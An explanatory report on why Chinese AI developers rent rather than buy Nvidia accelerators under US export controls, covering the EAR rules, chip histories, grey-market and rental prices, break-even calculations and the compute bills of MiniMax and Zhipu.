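# How and why Chinese AI developers rent computing power under US export controls

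## Chips, clouds and US export rules

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, instead get part of their computing power by paying cloud companies, in China or abroad, to run their work on chips the cloud companies own. US rules largely did not restrict such renting until 19 November 2026, when a rule took effect that requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

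### What an accelerator does

An accelerator is a chip that does AI calculations far faster than an ordinary computer's general-purpose processor. Most accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first developed for video games. The industry uses "GPU", "AI chip" and "accelerator" almost interchangeably.

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. Using the model mostly means multiplying tables of these numbers, called matrices, by other numbers that represent text or an image. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), GPUs suit AI because they have many small cores that carry out these multiplications in parallel. Since 2017, Nvidia has also put special matrix circuits, called Tensor Cores, on its data-centre chips. In one clock cycle, the first version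 could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps.

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and the chip processes it faster. AI tolerates the loss of precision well, so developers use 16-bit, 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers. The same researchers found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years up to 2025. If that pace has held, a company confined to the best chips of late 2022 now uses chips about a seventh as fast as the best its rivals can buy.

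### Training a model and running it

Training sets a model's parameters. The accelerators take in a batch of text, compute the model's predictions, measure the error, work backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjust all the parameters slightly. They repeat this until the model has processed trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per parameter per token. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

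6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need roughly 720 years to complete a training run that 10,000 of them could complete in 26 days.

Developers also have to link chips because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. A model's 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the extra data that training stores for each parameter can bring the total to about 1,600 gigabytes. At that size, a single copy of the model needs at least twenty chips. All the chips in a training run exchange results at every step, and a slow connection leaves thousands of them idle, so a cluster with a poor network is worth much less than the sum of its chips.

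When a company runs a finished model, which engineers call inference, the parameters no longer change, each token takes about a third of the computation it takes in training, and one user's request does not depend on another's. A group of chips smaller than a training cluster can therefore serve requests on its own, and the company adds more groups as its users multiply. Each group may still need many chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte each, the parameters alone fill the memory of 35 H100s.

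The difference between training and inference matters when judging a rental. Training needs one large, tightly linked block of chips for weeks or months, located almost anywhere. Inference needs steady capacity, which can be spread over many sites but is preferably not too far from users. Woodward and Rogoyski think countries with little AI capability of their own could control inference, but not training at the leaders' pace. They estimate that the United States and China hold about 90% of frontier computing power.

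### Clouds and the GPU-hour

A cloud company houses accelerators in a data centre and rents them out over a network. The customer can work entirely from its own offices, uploading data and code, starting the job and downloading the result, which after a training run is a file of parameters.

Two types of company dominate the business. Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Alibaba, are the largest general cloud companies. They rent out accelerators alongside storage, databases and other services, and use many of the chips for their own products. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave in the United States and Nebius in the Netherlands, are smaller and mainly rent out accelerators.

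Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of how much of its data-centre revenue comes from buyers other than hyperscalers. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. A second group, which combines AI clouds with industrial and other business customers, accounted for $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. That group is too broad to give a figure for neoclouds alone.

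Customers can rent a few accelerators by the hour, reserve a whole cluster for months or years, or pay per token to use a model that the cloud company runs. Cloud companies usually price chip rental by the GPU-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour. A thousand accelerators running for thirty days use 720,000 GPU-hours; the training run worked out above comes to about 6.3 million. Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip, does several times as much arithmetic in an hour as an H100, so prices per GPU-hour are comparable only for the same chip.

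### BIS, the EAR and the headquarters test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a sale needs a licence under the EAR depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The EAR apply to the Nvidia chips that TSMC manufactures in Taiwan because the foreign direct product rule extends the controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope of this provision for advanced chips.

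The EAR distinguish three events that can require a licence:

- An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, for example when a company in Malaysia sends its servers on to China.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A Malaysian company that sells its servers to the firm next door makes an in-country transfer, even if the machines never leave the rack.

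In October 2023 BIS added a test of ownership to its controls on advanced chips, because a Chinese company could otherwise avoid them by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong.

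Where a company is registered does not affect whether it counts as Chinese under the test. An August 2026 article on the technology news site The Next Web, *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, described a Singaporean shell company controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. Both companies count as Chinese because Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

### How the EAR measure a chip

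The EAR sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A chip that works in several number formats has a different product for each, and the highest one counts. For the version of the H100 that goes into large servers, the main results are:

- 16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800
- 64-bit: 67 × 64 ≈ 4,300

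Its TPP is therefore about 15,800. This calculation uses the chip's "dense" speed. Nvidia's data sheets often quote a speed twice as high, which the chip reaches only when at least two numbers in every group of four are zero and it can skip them. A common mistake is to put that higher speed into the formula, which gives a TPP of 31,700.

Since October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China. Some slower chips need one too, if they pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon. TPP doesn't measure memory, but memory often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but is better for inference because it has much more memory and a faster connection to it.

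### Which chips Nvidia could sell to China

The first rule, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with a fast link to other chips. It ended unlicensed sales to China of the A100 and the H100, which was just reaching the market. Nvidia then brought out the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which kept most of the arithmetic speed but had a slower link. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed from its criteria and adopted total processing performance (TPP), which ended unlicensed sales of those two chips as well.

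Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400. Nvidia could sell it without a licence until April 2025, when Washington began requiring one. Three months later, the US government told Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. But Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

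The H200 followed a similar sequence on a larger scale. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). To qualify for this review, a chip must fall within limits that include a TPP below 21,000. The older chips also qualify, but Blackwell, the generation after the H200, does not. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 to 3.54 times.

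In July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing let in the first deliveries in August, again case by case. Most of each buyer's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips per company, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered (EconoTimes, 2026, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*).

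Sales then picked up briefly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family (which includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200) to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, and no resumption had been reported by early December.

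According to the same article, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200, so either Nvidia has not booked most of these chips as sales to China or the count is too high. US export law already treats a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse as being in China, but the chip has not yet passed Beijing's controls on imports to the mainland.

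| Chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China | US side, December 2026 | Chinese side, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | 5,000 and 15,800 | Free sale ended October 2022 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 | Mainly chips already in the country |
| A800, H800 | 5,000 and 15,800 | Free sale from launch until October 2023 | As above | Mainly chips already in the country |
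| H20 | 2,400 | Free sale until April 2025; licensed sales allowed again from July 2025 | Licence needed; Nvidia not shipping | Officials discouraged purchases from summer 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licensed sales allowed from January 2026 | Licence needed; ten Chinese companies approved; Nvidia not shipping | Imports restricted; limited numbers admitted since August 2026 |

### Possession and use

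All the restrictions in the table concern the movement of a chip or the identity of the company that acquires it. Before November 2026, a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia needed a US licence to buy H100s, but a Malaysian-owned cloud company generally did not, and the rules largely left it free to rent the chips to ByteDance. In such a rental, the cloud company keeps the chips in Malaysia, while ByteDance's engineers send in their data over the network and retrieve the trained model. The Next Web observed in August 2026 that BIS had built its powers around the movement of physical goods, so it was unclear whether the agency could police cloud contracts at all.

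## The choice between buying and renting

In late 2026, a Chinese developer that wants Nvidia's newest chips has strong reasons to rent them. It cannot lawfully buy them, and a server on the grey market (resale outside Nvidia's authorised channels, often in breach of export controls) costs about as much as six years of rent. For a company that can pay the ordinary price and keeps the server busy, buying becomes cheaper than renting after little more than a year. Much of the financial case for renting therefore comes from the export controls, although Chinese start-ups also rent for reasons that start-ups everywhere share.

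### Five ways to get computing power

Developers who buy licensed Nvidia chips pay no smuggling premium. The H20 sold for $10,000 to $12,000 in 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Planned Latest China AI GPU Will Sell Like Hot Cakes*, and Chinese companies were willing to pay about twice that for the B30A, a planned Blackwell chip. But in early December 2026 Nvidia was not shipping licensed chips and Beijing was restricting imports, so a developer could not plan a training run around them.

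A Chinese company needs no US licence to buy Huawei's Ascend chips in China, although BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend models anywhere in the world could breach the EAR. Semafor reported in April 2026 that some of China's biggest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei chips. How well Chinese chips perform depends on the job. Knowledge Atlas, the listed company behind the Zhipu models, told investors in March 2026 that, by its own assessment, its models run inference about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones. Tom's Hardware's early 2026 article *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that the most advanced Chinese developers increasingly accept that domestic chips will not catch up with American ones soon.

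On the grey market, a developer can find chips that Nvidia is barred from selling to China, including the B300. The developer pays several times the ordinary price, gets no service or support from Nvidia, and may never receive a server. Caijing magazine's *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation of the B300 trade in Shenzhen, followed a broker called Zhou Zijie. In August he went to a hotel where he had heard an owner of B300s was staying. He found forty or fifty people waiting, and everyone he asked was another middleman. After two months he had not closed a deal. The magazine described a trade full of fraud and broken contracts, with legal risk under both Chinese and US law.

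**Renting in China.** The provider pays for the hardware, and the developer's data stays in the country. Many of the available chips are older models that entered China lawfully. Providers also rent out B300s, but Nvidia has never been allowed to sell those in China, so they almost certainly came through the grey market. Customers who rent them could also violate the EAR, which prohibit using an item that the user knows was exported illegally.

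**Renting abroad** has been the main lawful way for Chinese developers to use Blackwell chips, but it became less secure in November 2026. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners early that month. The new BIS rule followed on 19 November.

| Option | Legality, December 2026 | Price | Capital needed | Speed | Best chips | Risk of being cut off |
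|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy licensed chips | Lawful with a US licence and Chinese import approval | H20: $10,000–12,000 each in 2025 | High | Unpredictable; Nvidia not shipping | H200 | No new supply, but the buyer keeps what it has |
| Buy Chinese chips | Lawful in China; BIS warning on some Huawei chips | No smuggling premium | High | Depends on domestic output | Behind Nvidia's best, especially for training | Low |
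| Buy on the grey market | Usually breaches US controls | B300 server: about $3 million | Very high | Quick if the goods exist | B300 | No support; supply shrinks with each crackdown |
| Rent in China | Depends on how the chips entered the country | B300 server: up to 190,000 yuan a month in April 2026 | Low | Quick if capacity is free | Mostly older chips, some B300s | Moderate |
| Rent abroad | Provider may need a US licence for its chips | B300: $7.19 per GPU-hour on 24 November 2026 | Low | Quick if capacity is free | B300 | High since November 2026 |

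Renting is faster than buying, even for companies unaffected by export controls. New orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). A cloud company that ordered in early December 2026 would receive its chips between June and September 2027, while a company that rents can start work as soon as a provider has free machines.

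### B300 prices in 2025 and 2026

The comparison depends on the hourly rent of a B300 and the price of a server that contains eight of them. Both rose during most of 2026, but the server price in China rose far more. The dollar figures in brackets below use the April 2026 exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar.

| Date | Rent per GPU-hour | Price of a B300 server in China |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $4.55 | About 4 million yuan ($0.6 million) |
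| April 2026 | | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) |
| June 2026 | | Over 8 million yuan ($1.2 million) |
| September 2026 | | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) |
| October 2026 | $7.72 (end of month) | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) |
| November 2026 | $7.19 (24 November) | $2.8 million, later up to $3.4 million |
| Early December 2026 | | About $3 million |

The rents come from an index run by Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that says it tracks more than 200 data-centre companies. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, gave the figures in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). He says the rent climbed steadily from $4.55 and then fell during October, so it must have peaked above $7.72 and was already falling before the new rule took effect on 19 November. The rule may have prolonged the fall, since Jain says Asian providers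 with Chinese customers now have spare capacity that they are trying to offer to US clients.

According to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (Fang 方, 2026), B300 rents inside China, by contrast, rose by almost 10% between mid-November and early December, as customers who could not buy servers looked for machines to rent. The $7.19 index price is therefore a poor guide to what a developer pays in Shenzhen or Beijing.

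The early server prices come mainly from *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026), a Reuters report based on four industry sources. The sources linked the rise to a smuggling crackdown, particularly the US prosecution in March 2026 of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. The June figure comes from *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, a Tom's Hardware article that drew on the Financial Times. The September and October figures come from Caijing, which spoke to several traders. Most of the increase came before the November rule.

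The $3 million figure is weaker evidence than its wide circulation suggests. Fang took it from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. A week earlier, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) drew on a report for which the same newspaper had interviewed a Shenzhen vendor. At about that time, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) put the price at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US level. These articles probably share much of their material, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

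These figures are also asking prices, and it is unclear how many servers sold at them. Resellers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had sold out and that buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. Yet Stan reported thousands of B300s on offer after the rule. The October quotations make $3 million a plausible rough price, but a buyer might pay half a million dollars more or less.

### How long a server takes to pay for itself

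The simplest comparison asks how many years of rent would add up to the price of a server. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so eight B300s in constant use need 70,080 GPU-hours. At the rent of late November 2026:

70,080 × $7.19 ≈ $504,000 a year

A grey-market server at $3 million costs almost six times as much:

$3,000,000 ÷ $504,000 ≈ 6.0 years

In the United States, the same server cost about $550,000 in April 2026, according to Pan and colleagues, and Caijing gave the same price in October. At that price:

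$550,000 ÷ $504,000 ≈ 1.1 years

A buyer who pays the ordinary price recovers it in about thirteen months, while a grey-market buyer takes six years to recover the price of an identical machine. The grey-market buyer pays nearly $2.5 million more because of the extra cost of getting the machine into China.

Rents were lower in November 2025, at $4.55 per GPU-hour. A year's rent came to about $319,000, so the ordinary server took longer to pay for itself. Low utilisation also favours renting, because a company that rents by the hour can stop paying when it has no work, while an owner has already paid for the idle hours. The table shows how many years of rent equal the price of each server, before running costs.

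| Price of server | $7.19, all hours | $7.19, 40% of hours | $4.55, all hours | $4.55, 40% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $550,000 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| $3,000,000 | 6.0 | 14.9 | 9.4 | 23.5 |

A customer that has reserved a cluster for a year usually pays for it even when the machines stand idle, so the columns for all hours apply to that customer.

A fuller calculation includes running costs and the money the owner gets back by selling the server:

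T = (P − S) ÷ (70,080 × u × p − C)

Here T is the break-even time in years, P is the purchase price and S is the resale value. The hourly rent is p, u is the share of hours for which the developer would otherwise pay rent, and C is the yearly cost of owning the server, including power, space, repairs, staff and interest. Buying is cheaper if the developer will use the server for longer than T.

Excluding interest, C is small compared with the rent. A B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts. If cooling adds 30% and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, power costs about $16,000 a year. If space, repairs and a share of the engineers' time bring the total to $50,000 a year, and the server has no resale value, buying breaks even with renting after 1.2 years for the ordinary server and 6.6 years for the grey-market server.

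### What would reverse the answer

The choice depends most on the purchase price. If a developer expects to use a server constantly for four years, and rent stays at $7.19, buying is cheaper at any price below about $1.8 million. Grey-market prices rose above that level between June and September 2026. In late 2025, a server cost about $600,000 in China, only a fifth more than a US buyer paid. A company willing to break the law could have recovered that money in about two years at the rents of the time.

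The comparison between buying and renting was similar inside China in the spring. Pan and colleagues reported rents as high as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. If that was for one eight-chip server, as the context suggests, it came to about $4.76 per GPU-hour. A server cost 7 million yuan at the time, or about three years of rent. Even before the steep rise in the summer, a buyer needed to be confident of using the machine until 2029.

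At a price of $3 million, with the same running costs, buying breaks even with renting over four years if rent is about $11.40 per GPU-hour, nearly 60% above the index in late November. That would be a large increase, though it is possible in the Chinese market, where rents are rising.

Interest greatly reduces the grey-market buyer's savings. Borrowing $3 million at 10% a year costs $300,000 annually, two-thirds of what the owner saves by not renting. At the same rate, interest on an ordinary server is $55,000.

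Whether buying pays off also depends on how quickly the chip loses value. If Nvidia's chips keep improving at their recent pace, a B300 will have much faster competitors well before six years are up. If a B300 server's rent fell by 20% a year from the November level, the server could earn only about $2.5 million in total, however long it ran. A server bought for $3 million would never pay for itself, but the ordinary server would still recover its price early in its second year.

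However, shortages can delay that decline. B300 rents rose by 58% in the year to late November 2026. The price of a server with five-year-old A100 chips roughly tripled in China between late 2025 and June 2026, to as much as 600,000 yuan, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone who bought a B300 server for 4 million yuan in late 2025 could perhaps have sold it a year later for five times as much. Someone who paid $3 million and planned to sell after two years would need to resell the server for about $2.1 million, or 70% of the price, to do better than by renting. Such a buyer is betting that chips will stay scarce, and would lose that bet if the US government allowed Blackwell sales to China. Fang notes that President Trump has said this could happen in two or three years.

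The calculation also leaves out some expenses of buying and some drawbacks of renting. A training cluster needs fast networking and storage, which rent often includes but a buyer must pay for on top of the servers. A company that rents abroad has to move data across borders and may lose access halfway through a project. These factors are unlikely to close a gap between one year and six, but they could determine whether a company that can buy at close to the ordinary price does better to buy or rent.

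### What MiniMax and Zhipu spend on compute

MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese model developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, had to publish accounts that show how heavily they depend on rented compute. MiniMax reported in its draft prospectus that cloud services for training cost 460.8% of its revenue in 2024 and 266.5% in the first nine months of 2025. That comes to roughly $141 million on revenue of about $30.5 million in 2024, and roughly $142 million on revenue of about $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025.

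Zhipu's figures are similar. It spent 1.15 billion yuan on computing service fees in the first half of 2025, according to a January report by Caixin Global (2026). Its revenue in that period was only 191 million yuan. Its research and development budget was 1.59 billion yuan, according to prospectus figures reported in GMT8 Press' *Wisdom Map submits application* (2025).

| | MiniMax, 2024 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
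|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30.5 million | $53.4 million | 191 million yuan |
| Rented compute in research and development | $141 million | $142 million | 1.15 billion yuan |
| As a multiple of revenue | 4.6 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| As a share of research and development spending | 74% | 79% | 72% |

The last row also limits how much equipment the companies could have owned. When a company buys servers, it spreads their cost over several years as depreciation, and depreciation on training machines counts as research and development spending. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent about $38 million on research and development besides cloud services, including researchers' pay and any depreciation. Zhipu's equivalent figure was about 445 million yuan, when it employed some 800 people, most of them in research. Neither company could have been recording depreciation on a large fleet of its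 own servers, although servers bought near the end of the period would have added very little to these figures.

MiniMax also rents computing power for inference. Its cost of sales was about $41 million in the first nine months of 2025, or 76.7% of revenue. Cloud services for inference made up more than 90% of cost of sales in each full year that the prospectus covers. If that share held in 2025, the company's total cloud bill for the nine months was close to $180 million.

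About a third of that went to Alibaba Cloud. MiniMax bought $58.4 million of services from it during the period, up from $40,000 in all of 2022, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. Alibaba also held 13.66% of MiniMax's shares. A start-up can thus receive capital from a cloud company and pay part of it back as rent.

Lack of money explains much of this. Caixin Global (2026) reported in June that Zhipu's adjusted loss for 2025 was 3.18 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million. Both companies had recently raised their prices because demand was strong and compute was short. A business in that position would struggle to buy its own cluster in any country.

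MiniMax kept renting computing power even after it raised roughly $2 billion before costs in July 2026. It sold new shares for about HK$9.5 billion and issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds. These figures appear in its August circular, *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), in which MiniMax also asked shareholders to approve new limits on its purchases from Alibaba Cloud up to 2028.

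$2 billion would buy more than 3,600 B300 servers, with about 29,000 chips, at the ordinary price, but fewer than 700 servers at $3 million each. Because MiniMax is headquartered in Shanghai, it could not lawfully buy these servers at the ordinary price anywhere in the world without a US licence. With new capital, it could therefore afford to rent more computing power, but the money did little to help it buy Nvidia's best chips.

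### DeepSeek as an owner

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, is the main counterexample. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s for its own research. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

In the same report, DeepSeek estimated the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million by multiplying its 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Many readers took this figure for the cost of building the model, although it left out earlier research and experiments. A rental price is a reasonable way to value an owner's machine time, but it doesn't show how much money the owner needed up front.

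DeepSeek's decision to buy fits the break-even formula. High-Flyer had capital from another business, and Nvidia could at first sell both chips to Chinese companies without a licence, so early buyers did not have to pay a smuggling premium. A company that trains models continuously also rarely leaves its chips idle. Under those conditions, buying is normally cheaper than renting. A start-up founded after October 2023 could not have bought comparable chips on the same terms.

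It is less clear how DeepSeek has added capacity since. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in December 2025 that the company had built a new model with thousands of chips that others had dismantled overseas and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called the idea far-fetched, while DeepSeek did not respond, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). If the report is right, even the best-known developer that owns its chips had to turn to the grey market to keep up. Either way, DeepSeek's lawful early purchases are a poor guide to the options open to a buyer in late 2026.

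### Which reasons come from export controls

Young AI companies in every country rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of theirs from larger companies, though no export control forced them to. The most obvious reason to rent is that it requires less capital upfront. A thousand B300s cost about $69 million to buy at the ordinary price, while renting them for 30 days costs about $5.2 million at the November rate. A start-up may also not know whether it will need the chips in a year, and may prefer to leave the risk of obsolescence to the provider. Renting also saves it from hiring people to build and run a data centre.

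Export controls add further reasons:

- The lawful price disappears. For the newest chips, a Chinese buyer faces the grey-market price or no offer at all.
- Owning Nvidia hardware can itself be a risk. Many Chinese technology companies avoid holding it on their books because they fear US sanctions, according to the sources of Pan and colleagues.
- The newest chips are abroad. A European start-up can rent close to home, but a Chinese developer that wants a lawful Blackwell cluster has to send its work overseas.

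Zhipu would probably have rented computing power in early 2025 even if it had been headquartered in Europe with the same finances. Its losses were more than ten times its revenue, and few lenders would have paid for a large cluster. Tencent, which Jain names as a customer of Asian neoclouds, would be much less likely to rent if it were based in Europe, because it has the money to buy chips in quantity. China's hyperscalers together spent about $57 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to a UBS estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. That was only about a tenth of what their US counterparts spent, but it would have paid for a great many servers at $550,000 each.

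Interest in Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, shows the effect of the controls most directly. Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026, and the US bars its export to China. Chinese developers soon began negotiating to use Rubin systems in data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, Tom's Hardware reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Raising more money would not have let them obtain these chips in China, so the usual trade-off between the capital needed to buy and the cost of renting had little effect on their choice.

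Renting would still have left Chinese developers behind US companies that build their own clusters. A tenant shares capacity, depends on the operator's timetable and has less freedom to adapt the system to its software. A tenant that cannot get enough chips in one place has to train smaller models or run fewer experiments. Chinese developers had already found renting Blackwell chips costly and awkward, according to the same report.

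By December 2026, the November rule had made such plans harder to carry out. The largest companies (Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance) had begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that Fang cites.

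## Renting inside China

In late 2026, developers can rent most of Nvidia's recent chips inside China, as well as chips from several Chinese makers. Capacity for inference is easier to find than large clusters of fast chips for training. Many of the fastest chips available probably entered the country illegally, so assessing a domestic rental requires knowing which chips it uses and when they arrived.

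### From chip to rented server

Some providers own the servers they rent out, while others lease them from investors. SMM, a Shanghai company best known for its metal prices, bases its index of Chinese server rents on a standard lease (SMM 2026). The customer gets a whole server with eight H100s for at least a month, and the provider delivers it within two weeks. The price includes power for the chips, storage inside the server and an internet connection of up to one gigabit a second, but not maintenance or software for running models.

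Providers and customers negotiate contracts for large training clusters individually, and the index excludes customised capacity. The index price is therefore a better guide to the cost of renting a few servers than to that of renting a training cluster.

### What a provider has in stock

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article by the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates how many chips of each type China has acquired. The table combines these estimates with the dates when each chip could legally enter the country. The counts include chips that owners keep for their own use.

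The last column shows how long 10,000 chips of each type would need for the training run worked out earlier, which takes 10,000 H100s 26 days. These times are calculated as if every chip reached the same share of its top speed, so they are too low for chips with slow links or immature software.

| Class | Chip | Lawful entry into China | Estimated number | Days for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
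| Older stock | A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 82 |
| Older stock | A800 | November 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 82 |
| Older stock | H800 | March to October 2023 | 116,000 | 26 |
| Licensed stock | H20 | Until April 2025; later with a US licence | 1.5 million | 174 |
| Licensed stock | H200 | With a US licence and Chinese approval; first deliveries August 2026 | Tens of thousands | 26 |
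| Chinese-made | Huawei Ascend 910B | No import needed | 600,000 | 77 |
| Chinese-made | Huawei Ascend 910C | No import needed | 650,000 | 34 |
| Chinese-made | Cambricon, various | No import needed | 170,000 | 100 |
| Doubtful origin | H100, B200, B300, early H200s | Almost none | Equal to 452,000 H100s | 26 or fewer |

**Older stock.** The best evidence that older chips entered China legally is an invoice and a Chinese customs declaration dated before export controls covered them, with serial numbers that match the machines in the racks. An A100 needs closer checking than an A800 or H800, which Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia kept selling A100s elsewhere after October 2022, so a trader could have brought one into China later. The H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, is the strongest training chip in this class.

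**Licensed stock.** An invoice should be enough paperwork for an H20 bought before April 2025. Later purchases also need a US licence. The H20 is a poor training chip, but its fast memory makes it arguably better than an H100 for inference, according to ChinaTalk. An H200 needs both a US licence and Chinese import approval. Any H200s that a provider was already renting out from a mainland data centre in spring 2026 did not come from the deliveries that Beijing let in that August.

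**Chinese-made chips** raise no question of smuggling, although the BIS warning about certain Ascend models still applies. Their real performance is harder to establish. ChinaTalk notes that outsiders have not yet tested whether Huawei's chips and software match their specifications.

Some chips rented out inside China are of doubtful origin. SMM uses the H100 as the benchmark for its index, but ChinaTalk's tally of lawful purchases includes no H100s. A provider that offers H100s in China should therefore be able to show a purchase from before October 2022 or a licence from 2026, but neither is possible for a B200 or B300.

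ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in about as much computing power as Chinese companies lawfully bought from abroad. Without the H20, which adds little to training, smuggled chips account for about two-thirds of the combined total. These estimates are very uncertain. Those for smuggled chips range from the equivalent of 193,500 H100s to 1.35 million, and news of a single US prosecution raised the central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. It is also unclear how many smuggled chips work in large clusters without service from Nvidia.

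### Who rents out the chips

Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine belong to companies that could afford large orders of Nvidia chips while these were still sold freely. These companies also develop their own models, so cloud customers compete with their provider's engineers for the same machines. In November 2023, Alibaba said that US export controls could damage its ability to serve cloud customers, and it dropped a plan to spin off its cloud business.

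China's three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, also sell computing power. They have begun to offer model use in packages that resemble mobile data plans, according to 中财网's *算力租价飙升 Token运营开启盈利新飞轮* (2026), a summary of a broker's note. A customer who buys tokens this way does not choose a chip and may never learn which one ran the model.

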